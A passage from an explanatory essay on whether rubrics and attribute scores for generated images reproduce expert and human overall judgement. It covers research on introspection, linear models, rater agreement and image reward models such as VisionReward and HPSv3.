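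The second study is closer to the use of a rubric. In it, 243 students chose college courses, and the "expert opinion" consisted of evaluations by other students. Some participants analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who search for reasons may settle on poor criteria, whereas people who rate many attributes may judge more moderately and distinguish less sharply between the options.

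Later work varied the materials and the procedure. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, again used college courses, but modified the method to examine how the effect arises. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 women students two art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Each student could take one home. In the control group, 20 of the 21 students chose an art poster, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had first written down their reasons. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

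The written reasons suggest why. Students found about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, even though similar students in the control group didn't much like these posters. It is easier to say why a cat on a rope is funny than what is good about a Monet. The ratings students gave after writing down their reasons matched those reasons very closely, with an average correlation of 0.93.

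An image rubric may include attributes just because they are easy to name, and raters may then give them too much weight. The order of questions may matter too. The annotators for *ImageReward* ranked images only after scoring them on criteria, and a similar exercise shifted the students' choices. Researchers could test whether order matters by having half the raters give their overall judgement before scoring the criteria, then comparing both halves' judgements with those of experts.

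### Experts have the vocabulary

The effect probably does not carry over to trained experts. The jam study compared students' preferences with an expert ranking from *Consumer Reports*, whose seven trained tasters had rated 45 jams on 16 characteristics such as sweetness and aroma. The students' unexplained preferences therefore came close to a judgement that the experts had made attribute by attribute. This fits better with the idea that novices are bad at finding reasons than with the idea that quality cannot be broken into parts.

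The poster study has some direct evidence on the effect of training. Among students who had taken few art courses, giving reasons lowered the average rating of the art posters from 7.39 to 5.56 on a nine-point scale and raised that of the humorous posters from 3.63 to 6.08. Among those who had taken more, ratings of the art posters stayed about the same (6.25 and 6.50) and those of the humorous posters rose only from 4.17 to 4.97. The evidence is weak, because only 35 students answered the question about art courses and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The students who had taken more courses were also still undergraduates, with far less training than professional painters.

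Wine is a more pointed comparison because people can drink it for years without learning to describe it. In *The misremembrance of wines past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) asked people to taste a wine, describe it and later pick it out from others. Describing the wine made untrained regular drinkers worse at recognising it, but not novices or trained experts. Melcher and Schooler suggest that describing a wine does harm when a person's ability to taste it exceeds their ability to put the taste into words. On this account, the novices had little tasting skill to disrupt, and the experts had words that fitted what they tasted.

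Training can build such a vocabulary deliberately. Food scientists train a panel of tasters by giving them a physical sample for each term, so that "sweet" at a certain strength refers to a particular solution they have all tasted. This answers part of Polanyi's point, since the tasters learn each word together with the thing it stands for. An image rubric could pair its terms with reference pictures in the same way. This would probably work better for blurred edges than for visual rhythm, a term that two painters may have learned to use for different things.

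The result for untrained wine drinkers also suggests that someone with a good eye but no practice in explaining their judgements, such as a collector or a self-taught painter, may write a poor rubric even if they judge images very well.

### Experts choose what to look at, and a formula adds it up

The strongest case for written criteria comes from research on prediction. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviews studies that compared expert judges with simple formulas using the same information. The formula is a linear model, a weighted sum:

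score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an attribute, such as a student's test score, and each w is its weight. The psychologist Robyn Dawes calls a model proper if its weights give the best possible prediction and improper if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition or a decision to weight everything equally.

One of his examples concerns images. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the coded features did. The doctors evidently knew which features to look for and could code them, but they combined them badly.

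Dawes also describes models of the judges themselves. A researcher fits the weights to an expert's past judgements and then uses the formula in the expert's place. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the true outcomes in five studies. For random weights, the researchers fixed the sign of each weight and drew its size at random.

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
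|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges they were derived from in every row. Models with random weights did about as well, so although a model removes the expert's inconsistency, the expert's particular weights cannot have contributed much. Choosing the right attributes and the direction in which each one counts mattered more. This is encouraging for rubrics, because experts find it far easier to say that blurred edges are bad than how bad they are compared with faulty lighting.

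Dawes states that the results depend on each attribute being conditionally monotone, meaning that more of it always goes with a higher outcome, whatever the values of the other attributes. This allows the size of an attribute's effect to depend on the others. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters calculated each value from size (i), eccentricity (j) and greyness (k) as ij + jk + ik. Equal weights still gave a correlation of 0.97, because more of any attribute always went with a higher value.

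The effect of pale colour, Sibley's example, does change direction. Suppose it improves half the pictures in a set and spoils the other half to the same degree. Its best weight in a linear model is then zero, so the model leaves out something the expert considers every time. Sibley and Dawes disagree less than they seem to, because Dawes is describing features whose effect keeps the same direction, while Sibley is describing features whose effect changes.

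Rubric writers can recode some of the attributes Sibley describes, which can count for or against a work, so that they count in only one direction. Dawes assigns this kind of coding to experts. For example, the painting tree's label for a closed circle counts only against a painting. Recoding attributes this way makes the list of labels longer, and some of the labels require expert judgement to apply.

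Most of the outcomes in Dawes's studies, such as a patient's survival time or a student's grades, could be checked independently of the judge, so a formula could be more accurate than the expert. If the target is a painter's own judgement of a painting, a formula can at best match it. Dawes cites research in which linear models predicted experts' judgements well, again where attributes counted in one direction. He also passes on the psychologist Paul Hoffman's warning that such a model imitates the judge's results without describing the judge's thinking. A rubric could therefore reproduce painters' verdicts and still describe poorly how they look at paintings.

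### Agreement without criteria

The psychologist Teresa Amabile found a way to measure expert judgement without asking anyone to define it. She described this method, the consensual assessment technique, in *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982). She defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is.

In a typical study, each participant makes something, such as a paper collage, from the same materials. People who know the field, in this case artists, then rate the collages for creativity. The researcher gives them no criteria or training, and they don't confer. They see the collages in different random orders and rate them against one another, not against great works of art. They also rate technical quality and aesthetic appeal, so the researcher can check that the creativity ratings don't just measure how well made or pretty the collages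 are. Amabile therefore does ask judges to rate specific attributes, but she lets them decide what each attribute means.

The method stands or falls with agreement, and a panel can be reliable even if its members agree only modestly. If any two judges correlate r on average, the reliability of the average of k judges is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the average correlation between two judges' ratings is r = 0.3, the mean rating of ten judges has a reliability of 0.81. But ten painters from one academy may agree only because they share a prejudice.

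A panel of this kind records the judgement that Sibley and Polanyi thought no list could replace, including whatever the experts cannot explain. But its ratings don't show an artist what to change, and they apply only to the set of pictures the judges saw. The method also requires judges who know the field, unlike the users who picked images for *Pick-a-Pic*.

It may be most useful for testing a rubric. One panel of experts judges a set of images without criteria, other raters apply the rubric to the same images, and a formula fitted on part of the set predicts the panel's verdicts on the rest. The expected correlation between the predictions and the panel's average can't exceed the square root of that average's reliability, which is 0.90 for the ten judges above. A rubric that reaches 0.85 has captured nearly everything the experts agree on. If it reaches only 0.5, the researchers can go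 back to the experts with the images that the panel placed far above or below the rubric's prediction and ask what they saw.

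## Do attribute scores add up to the overall judgement?

Researchers can test how much of an overall judgement a rubric captures by predicting the judgement from the attribute scores. They take pairs of images where people have chosen one, have a model score the attributes, and fit a formula that predicts the choice from the scores. They then check how often the formula picks the image people chose in pairs that weren't used to fit it. They compare this accuracy with that of a reward model trained directly on people's choices, which can learn from anything visible in the images. If the formula is as accurate as the reward model, the attributes probably cover most of what decided the choices.

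A formula based on attribute scores may predict the overall judgement worse than another model because the rubric lacks an attribute that mattered to people, the judge scored the attributes wrongly, the formula combines correct scores badly, or the two models learned from different amounts of data. The people in these studies were users, paid annotators and AI researchers rather than experts such as painters or dermatologists, so the results apply more to general preference than to expert judgement.

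### A weighted sum of yes-or-no answers

Xu, Huang and colleagues trained a vision-language model to answer the yes-or-no questions of *VisionReward* and gave each question a weight. An image's score, R, is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes. This is the linear model that Dawes studied, with 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, except that the vision-language model does the coding rather than experts.

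The researchers fitted the weights to 44,000 pairs of images with human choices, 24,000 from the dataset of Wu and colleagues and 20,000 from *ImageReward*. For each pair, they subtracted one image's answers from the other's, so a question with the same answer for both images has no effect. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predict the choices, with R as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. R depends only on the answers to the questions, whereas an ordinary reward model computes it from the image in a way that is hard to inspect.

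*VisionReward* can be compared with HPSv2, a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained directly on people's choices. On test pairs from Wu and colleagues' dataset, HPSv2 predicted 83.3 per cent of choices and *VisionReward* 81.7 per cent. Xu, Huang and colleagues also made 500 new pairs with the generator SDXL. Excluding pairs that people considered equal, *VisionReward* was right on 59.5 per cent of these and HPSv2 on 55.6 per cent. With ties included, *VisionReward* scored 51.8 per cent and HPSv2 48.4 per cent. Both models were less accurate on the new pairs, probably because the two images in each pair came from the same generator and differed less. HPSv2 had an advantage on Wu and colleagues' dataset, although *VisionReward* also took more than half of its regression pairs from it. With only 500 new pairs, a gap of four points could be partly luck. The safest reading is that the weighted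 sum predicts about as well as the direct model, which is a good result for a method that uses only a list of answers.

These figures come from the 2026 published version. The 2024 preprint by Xu, Huang and colleagues has the same accuracies but codes a no as −1 instead of 0, which changes the size of the weights but not the order of the images. The published version adds the reward model of Zhang and colleagues to the comparison. That model had the highest accuracy of all on the older dataset, at 83.5 per cent, but the lowest of the specialised reward models on the new pairs, at 50.7 per cent, barely above chance.

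The preprint also reports how many choices the regression needs. With 100 pairs, the sum predicted 76.5 per cent of choices in the older dataset. Accuracy rose to 80.3 per cent with 500 pairs and 81.3 per cent with 4,000, but did not improve further with 16,000. Most of the work therefore goes into writing the questions and teaching the judge to answer them, and the exact weights matter less, much as Dawes found with human judges.

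### What the weights mean

An advantage of a weighted sum is that anyone can read the weights. The preprint lists 60 questions for images. Five only establish whether something, such as a hand or a background, is present, and these get no weight. Another 27 have a weight of zero. Matching the prompt has the largest weight, 2.35, which is more than all the other questions combined (2.24). The next largest, 0.58, belongs to the question of whether the image avoids being empty. Comparing prompt match with the other questions is not quite fair, because its score comes from a separate program that gives a graded result instead of a yes or no.

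It is tempting to read this list as a description of taste, but some of the entries show why that would be a mistake:

| Question | Correlation with people's preference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 0.297 | 2.354 |
| Does it avoid being fragmented? | 0.288 | 0.115 |
| Does it avoid being blurry? | 0.284 | 0.065 |
| Do the details avoid being very coarse? | 0.247 | 0 |
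| Are the colours beautiful? | 0.115 | 0 |

The absence of blur correlates with people's preferences almost as strongly as prompt match does, yet its weight in the regression is tiny. A blurry image also tends to have coarse details and to be hard to recognise, so the answers to these questions overlap, and the regression can put the weight for all of them on any one. It even gave some desirable qualities negative weights, so that a yes would have lowered the score. Xu, Huang and colleagues set those weights to zero and repeated the fit until the rest settled. A zero for beautiful colours therefore shows only that the question added nothing useful to the others, not that people don't care about colour.

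A question may also get a zero weight because the judge answers it badly. The judge was right in only 26 per cent of test cases when asked whether the hands in a picture are essentially correct. A regression could not have made good use of those answers, even if people care a lot about hands.

### When attribute labels made predictions worse

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) expected attribute labels to help a reward model, particularly when it has few examples to learn from. They used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had produced for more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a purpose, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide. The researchers averaged these ratings into one overall score per image.

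One reward model learned to predict the overall score directly. The others used a small neural network to predict the attributes, then a weighted sum to turn them into an overall score. This design is called a concept bottleneck because the overall score can use only the information about an image that the named attributes capture. A rubric restricts human raters in the same way if they report only its attribute scores.

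Eight of the twelve attributes described the image: distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing and funny. The other four described how well the image matched the objects, actions, properties and relations in the prompt. No person labelled any of them. PaLI, a vision-language model from Google, scored the eight image attributes. A program called VQ² scored the other four by turning the prompt into questions and checking the answers against the image.

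The model trained on overall scores was better at telling good images from bad ones than the models that used attribute scores. Collins and colleagues measured this by the probability that a model scores a good image above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. All the results lay between about 0.54 and 0.70. Using all twelve attributes worked better than using the eight image attributes alone.

The direct model's lead grows if the labelling budget is fixed. Collins and colleagues assumed that labelling one attribute uses as much of the budget as giving one overall score, so labelling twelve attributes for one image would use as much as giving overall scores to twelve images. That assumption overstates the budget that attributes need. When the researchers later timed people comparing images, an overall comparison took 53 seconds on average, a comparison for distortion took 56 and one for funniness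 took 13. All eight image attributes together took about 186 seconds, three and a half times as long as the overall comparison.

The better predictions also had little practical effect. The researchers used the direct model and the twelve-attribute model to select the best newly generated images, then asked people which model's selections they preferred. People chose the direct model's image 25.6 per cent of the time and the attribute model's 24.9 per cent, and were unsure the remaining 49.5 per cent.

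Collins and colleagues considered several explanations for the disappointing result. People might have had other attributes in mind, PaLI might score attributes differently from people, or a weighted sum might be too simple. To separate the choice of attributes from the other explanations, they ran a second experiment with an artificial target, so that they knew exactly which attributes determined the judgement. A decision tree used PaLI's scores to check whether an image was photorealistic, then whether it was visually compelling, then whether it was chaotic, and labelled it good or bad.

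This time attribute labels helped. A model that learned the three relevant attributes predicted the tree's verdicts better than one that learned from the verdicts alone. Adding the five irrelevant attributes made little difference. But a model that learned only irrelevant attributes did far worse than the others, because its bottleneck discarded the information needed to predict the verdicts.

Together, the two experiments suggest that attribute labels help when they are the right ones and do harm when the wrong ones replace the overall judgement. They do not settle what went wrong in the first experiment, because the second removed two possible causes at once, labelling errors and uncertainty about which attributes mattered. There were no labelling errors in the second experiment because PaLI's own scores determined the target. Even so, the best model fell short of a perfect score. Collins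 and colleagues suspect that the fixed numerical summaries of the images given to the model lacked some of the necessary detail.

*VisionReward* did better with attributes, but it had about five times as many questions and a judge trained on human answers, so the two results are compatible. The images Collins and colleagues used are also old for this field. Gross distortions are rarer in pictures from current generators, so people may judge those pictures by different attributes.

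### Finding the criteria in the choices

If the wrong attributes do so much damage, it makes sense to look for the right ones in the choices themselves. Kao and colleagues did this with the 256 pairs from which their vision-language model drew its first criteria. For each criterion, the judge's score is the probability it assigns to the answer yes, a number between 0 and 1. The regression then minimises:

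loss = −Σ log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) + λ × Σ |w|

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting people's choices badly. The second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of weight, so a criterion that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out.

The procedure next examines the pairs that the surviving criteria rank wrongly. The vision-language model receives the prompt, both images and the current rubric, and identifies what the rubric is missing. It then writes new criteria to fill the gap, and the regression runs again. Early rounds concentrate on pairs where the rubric's prediction was confident but wrong, which should reveal large gaps. Later rounds concentrate on pairs where both images score highly and the rubric needs finer distinctions. The procedure drops a pair after selecting it more than four times, on the assumption that some choices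 are noise.

Kao and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, as the judge. They started with an existing method for extracting rules, which predicted 59.1 per cent of choices in MMRB2, a benchmark that the criteria had not come from. Selecting criteria by regression raised accuracy only to 59.2 per cent when negative weights were allowed, but to 60.1 per cent when all weights had to be positive. Further rounds with randomly chosen pairs gave 60.3 per cent, and rounds with misranked pairs gave 61.3 per cent. Choosing a more varied set of starting pairs raised the final figure to 62.5 per cent. The gain from positive weights is small, but it is consistent with Dawes's advice to decide in advance whether each attribute counts for or against.

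The table compares the result with HPSv3, Ma and colleagues' reward model, which was trained directly on a far larger set of choices. "Alone" means the judge saw both images and picked one without a rubric. "With criteria" means it scored each image separately on criteria learned from HPSv3's training data.

| Model | MMRB2, alone | MMRB2, with criteria | HPSv3's test set, alone | HPSv3's test set, with criteria |
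|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 62.5% | 60.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 65.4% | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.8% | 70.8% | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| HPSv3 | 59.4% | – | 74.0% | – |

With the smallest judge, the learned criteria beat HPSv3 by three points on unfamiliar data but lose to it by ten on HPSv3's own test set. HPSv3, the direct model, has evidently learned a good deal about its own raters and images that the criteria miss, and much of this does not carry over to other data. Even on MMRB2, where the criteria have the advantage overall, HPSv3 scores higher in two of the benchmark's five parts.

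With the stronger judge, Gemini, the criteria lead HPSv3 by more than eleven points on MMRB2 and trail it by only four on HPSv3's test set. But Gemini does just as well on MMRB2 without a rubric, and criteria learned from the *Pick-a-Pic* choices raised its score only slightly, to 71.4 per cent. Most of the lead on unfamiliar data therefore comes from the judge rather than the rubric. The criteria are more useful on HPSv3's test set, where they add 4.4 points, presumably because they describe what that group of raters tends to like.

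The criteria also let a judge score one image at a time, which is convenient for training a generator. When Qwen3-VL-8B scored single images without criteria, it ranked only 26.5 per cent of MMRB2 pairs correctly, but most of the failures were ties. Counting each tie as half right raises the figure to 58.0 per cent, so the criteria helped mainly by separating images that the judge had scored the same without them.

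### A rubric without a sum

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* keeps the learned rubric but does not give its criteria numerical weights or add up scores. For each pair of images where people's preference is known, a vision-language model writes up to five short rubrics explaining that preference. A separate step checks whether each rubric reproduces the original choice, and the model revises or discards those that fail. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into one organised rubric, which the judge uses to compare two new images side by side and choose the better one.

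The rubric helped every judge tested. On the text-to-image part of MMRB2, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 57.6 to 62.7 per cent, GPT-5 from 70.5 to 74.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75.1 to 78.9. On HPSv3's own test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.6 per cent without the rubric and 78.3 with it, slightly better than the direct model, HPSv3, at 76.9.

The strong judges gained about four points on MMRB2, whereas Gemini-3-Flash gained nothing there from the criteria of Kao and colleagues, possibly because a judge comparing two images can weigh the criteria differently for each pair. The judges and rubrics also differ, so the figures can't prove this explanation.

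*Auto-Rubric as Reward* presents the gains as evidence that such models already encode people's preferences and only lack a structured way of applying them. The results fit that account, but they do not show that attributes add up to the overall judgement, because the judge still makes an overall judgement at the end and the rubric only guides what it looks at. *RubricRM* trains a model both to write a rubric for each prompt and to judge by it. After training on 31,800 text-to-image comparisons, a nine-billion-parameter version reached 72.0 per cent on MMRB2, well above the untrained 8B judges.

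### People and models reach similar verdicts differently

A model could also predict people's overall choices while weighting the attributes differently than people do. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) looked for this by collecting overall and attribute judgements on the same pairs of images. More than 40 AI researchers compared pictures from open generators, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion and its relatives. They chose the better picture overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, composition, style, artefacts, anatomy and the presence of the requested objects. "Composition" here meant the number and position of things in the prompt, not artistic arrangement.

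People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of objects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general models in the study, also gave higher overall ratings to pictures that they rated higher for aesthetics. But Claude's overall ratings correlated strongly with the presence of objects too, and GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes correlated very weakly with one another.

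Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that models can match people on the overall rating and still process the picture quite differently. The match was modest. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated 0.46 with people's, slightly less than the 0.50 for PickScore, a much smaller model trained on people's choices between images.

The human correlations are also hard to interpret, because a single rater gave all seven ratings for each pair. A rater who likes a picture may mark it up for style and anatomy too, just as Sadler's teacher adjusts the scores to fit the grade. In that case the overall judgement would be influencing the attribute ratings, and GPT-4o's more independent ratings might be an advantage. A better test would have some people rate the attributes and others rate the overall quality.

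The weak role of requested objects seems to contradict *VisionReward*, where prompt match has the largest weight. This is partly because the question in *VisionReward* covers the whole prompt, while Parthasarathy and colleagues put position, number, colour and style under other attributes. If both pictures contain the requested objects, as will often happen with a simple prompt, the presence of those objects cannot explain why people prefer one picture, even though they would mind very much if an object were missing. The correlations therefore depend on the pictures being compared, and a different collection could give a different ranking of attributes.

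Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested single attributes on artificial pictures. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D model of a human body with its joints in either normal or impossible positions. A human evaluator judged 78.2 per cent of the pictures correctly. None of the general models, which all date from 2024, exceeded 52 per cent, and the best of the smaller models that the researchers trained reached 57.6. Models whose training data included such anatomy pictures did no better than 55.4. The general models tended to reject bodies in lively but possible poses, such as kicking a ball. When the researchers asked them to state the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their verdicts on the whole body were still only 46 to 54 per cent correct.

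### One fatal flaw

A weighted sum lets a picture make up for any fault with enough merits elsewhere. Take two portraits that both show hands and get the same answers to nearly every question in *VisionReward*. Portrait A has bright colours and badly deformed hands. Portrait B has perfect hands and dark colours. With the weights in the preprint, the answers that differ count as follows:

| Question | Weight | Portrait A | Portrait B |
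|---|---|---|---|
| Are the colours bright? | 0.076 | yes | no |
| Are the colours not dark? | 0.077 | yes | no |
| Are the hands perfect? | 0.072 | no | yes |
| Total | | 0.153 | 0.072 |

Portrait A wins, although most people who needed a portrait would probably reject it. The other questions about hands have zero weight, so a hand with seven fingers scores the same as one with a slight error.

A larger weight would repair this example. For deformed hands to lose against any combination of merits, the weight would have to exceed all the others combined. Even then, the sum would treat the remaining merits wrongly. Suppose a client thinks a portrait with good hands is worth 10 if the colours are good and 6 if they are dull, and a portrait with deformed hands is worth 0 in either case. Better colours are then worth 4 points in one portrait and nothing in the other. In a sum of separate attributes,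 better colours always add the same amount. To express the client's view, the formula has to multiply:

value = hands × (6 + 4 × colours)

Here each attribute scores 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. The difference between the sum of these scores and the overall judgement matters for training, because a generator trained on the sum can raise its score by improving the colours of unusable portraits.

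A higher total score can hide a worse score on one dimension, even when no flaw is fatal. Xu, Huang and colleagues used total scores to select 5,270 pairs of videos for training. In 1,456 of those pairs, the winner was worse than the loser on at least one broad dimension.

Ban and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined predicted human preference with checklist scores, and found that a plain weighted average made a poor training signal. They added a veto. Let z be an image's preference score compared with the average of its batch, so that a positive z means better than average. If a detector finds a known fault, the image's preference score becomes:

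z with veto = min(z, 0)

One detector looks for garbled text that nobody asked for. Another compares the image with one from the original generator to check whether a picture that should be a cartoon has drifted towards photorealism. An attractive image with a detected fault gets no credit for being attractive, and an unattractive one keeps its negative score. The generator earns no points merely for avoiding these faults.

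Ban and colleagues also apply some criteria only to certain prompts. If a prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding a woman or some flowers is a reasonable artistic choice, so the checklist against unwanted additions does not apply. A language model decides which prompts call for a strict reading. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, they agreed with the model on this question in 89.5 per cent of cases. After making these exceptions, Ban and colleagues add the three remaining parts of the score with equal weights.

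This kind of veto only works for faults that someone has already written a detector for. A judge that compares two whole images, as in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, could reject a picture for a fault that no detector covers, but its verdict alone would not show which fault it was.

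## How far do experts agree with one another?

A rubric can reproduce "the expert's judgement" only if different experts reach roughly the same one. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) offers a good test in interface design, because 20 professional designers judged the same mobile screens. Two language models wrote the code for the screens, with four versions for each of 100 descriptions. Each designer compared every pair of versions, making six comparisons per description and 600 in total. They chose among four answers, from "A much better than B" to "B much better than A", and could not declare a tie.

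### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. When 20 designers judged which screen was better, raw agreement averaged 0.624 across the 190 possible pairs of designers. If 15 designers prefer one screen and five prefer the other, 115 of the 190 pairs agree, or 0.605. A vote of 16 to four gives 0.663. The designers' average therefore corresponds to a vote of about three to one.

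Designers who tossed coins would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The designers chose screen A 49 per cent of the time and screen B 51 per cent, so p_e is almost exactly 0.5:

κ = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The designers' agreement was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

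Kappa compares two raters at a time, so Peng and colleagues averaged it over the pairings. Krippendorff's alpha covers any number of raters at once and works with disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement that would result from pooling everyone's labels and dealing them out at random. For the designers, D_o is 0.376 and D_e is 0.5, so alpha is also 0.248. Alpha also lets researchers count some disagreements as smaller than others, for example when raters give neighbouring marks on a scale.

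With all four answers, raw agreement falls to 0.386 and alpha to 0.104. The designers gave the two mild answers 37.0 and 38.6 per cent of the time and the two strong ones 11.8 and 12.6 per cent. Squaring and adding these shares gives a chance agreement of 0.315, and the same formula then yields about 0.103. This close match suggests that the published alpha was calculated as if the four answers had no order, so that "better" and "much better" for the same screen count as complete disagreement. Designers also differed widely in how often they gave mild answers, from 6 per cent of the time for one to 99.5 per cent for another. These differences probably account for much of the drop, since two designers could pick the same screen every time and still have a raw agreement of zero if one always answered "better" and the other "much better".

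Agreement also varied widely between comparisons. Peng and colleagues report disagreement of at least 96 per cent on 28.5 per cent of them. The 96 per cent must be a share of the maximum possible disagreement, because even a vote of ten to ten leaves only 100 of the 190 pairs of designers in disagreement. A vote of 12 to eight leaves 96, so more than a quarter of the comparisons were probably at least that close. Designers agreed most about forms (72 per cent raw agreement) and least about login screens, media players, cameras and pages of terms (54 to 57 per cent). Forms have a clear purpose, which may make it easier to see which version works better.

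Correcting for chance matters even more for a rubric with many rare labels. Suppose two painters check 100 paintings for a closed circle, and each marks five, with two in common. They agree on 94 paintings, but on only two of the eight that either of them marked. Because both usually answer no, they would agree on 90.5% of the paintings by chance, and kappa is only 0.37. A high percentage of agreement across hundreds of labels may therefore mostly reflect the rarity of most faults.

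### Shared concerns, different priorities

Peng and colleagues later asked the designers to explain their choices in the 106 comparisons with the closest votes. Thirteen designers took part and wrote 1,378 reasons. A program grouped their sentences by meaning, and GPT-5 named the groups and merged related ones. The designers most often mentioned a clean, readable layout, followed by the main buttons and controls, a modern and polished look, colour and contrast, the organisation of the information, and clear icons.

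Designers who voted differently often had the same concern but drew different conclusions from it. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others preferred a denser one that showed more prices or ways to get help. Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, while others thought dark or saturated colours looked more premium. They also disagreed about decorative pictures, and about whether a camera screen should have one obvious button or show more of its modes.

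These findings need some caution. GPT-5 received the reasons from both sides and had to describe the main trade-off, so it would probably have found one in any case. The designers also explained choices they had already made, and the poster study by Wilson and colleagues showed how readily people find reasons that do not match their original liking. Still, the conflicts are concrete enough to show why naming attributes does not make designers agree. Take two designers who give two screens identical scores out of ten:

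| | Calmness | Range of options | Total for designer 1 | Total for designer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Screen B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Designer 1 gives calmness a weight of 0.7 and options a weight of 0.3, and designer 2 does the reverse. They score every attribute the same way but choose different screens because their weights differ. Defining calmness more precisely would not resolve the disagreement, since they already mean the same thing by it.

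Experts sometimes disagree even about whether an attribute is good. If a rubric asks whether the colours are dark, most designers will give the same answer, but that doesn't establish whether the dark colours improve the screen. Asking whether the colours suit the app brings the disagreement back. Fixed weights produce a single total for everyone, but they impose one set of priorities. Peng and colleagues avoided this by also training models of individual designers.

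### Does a rubric raise agreement?

Teachers have used rubrics for much longer than image researchers. A 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby is a standard reference for the claim that rubrics make marking more reliable. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) examined 20 articles on universities and found that rubrics tend to help markers interpret students' work in a relatively similar way. It also called for more rigorous methods and more attention to validity. Some of its evidence is instructors' own impression that they marked more consistently, which is weaker than a measurement. Markers who interpret work similarly may also still give quite different grades. *Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) reports that agreement between teachers in Sweden is low, even though grades there decide admission to schools and universities, and that attempts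 to increase it have not worked.

For generated images, *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) has the most direct comparison. Crowd workers rated 200 captioned images, half real photographs and half made by Stable Diffusion, on five-point scales under two versions of the instructions. One version used general labels, and the other described each point on the scale more exactly. With the more exact descriptions, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for match with the caption and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity (how real the image looks).

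The first increase is good evidence that exact wording helps, although 0.26 is still low. The second is harder to interpret because the question changed from the general quality of the image to whether it looked real or AI-generated. Half the images were real photographs, so the new question had a correct answer. The workers may have agreed more because the new question was easier.

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, compared four ways of asking whether an image matches its prompt. Annotators rated the whole image on a scale, judged the prompt word by word, answered questions about its content, or compared two images side by side. The researchers used images from four generators and two sets of about 1,000 prompts, one drawn from existing collections and one written to test particular skills. The table gives the average alpha for each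 method:

| Method | Existing prompts | Prompts written for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image on a scale | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Word by word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Questions about the content | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Side by side | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Breaking the judgement into parts usually raised agreement, but on the existing prompts, annotators agreed less on the questions than on the scale for two of the four generators. Agreement on side-by-side comparisons was surprisingly low, since Otani and colleagues expected comparisons to be easier and more consistent than ratings. One possible reason is that two images of the same prompt may match it about equally well, so annotators have to decide on small differences. A rating scale also covers obvious failures, which are easy to agree on.

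The method also affected which generator scored lowest, even though agreement within each method was high. On the existing prompts, Imagen had the lowest average on the rating scale, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest when annotators answered questions.

Both studies concern realism or how well an image matches its prompt, so they provide little evidence about composition or atmosphere. In design, Peng and colleagues note that earlier projects had designers rate and rank screens under written guidelines, but the training signal was still noisy because designers interpreted the guidelines subjectively and had different preferences. A proper test for painting would randomly assign painters to judge the same pictures with or without a rubric, then compare how much the painters in each group agree on which picture is better. Agreement on the individual labels would not be enough, as the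 example of the two imaginary designers shows.

### Attributes that raters can check

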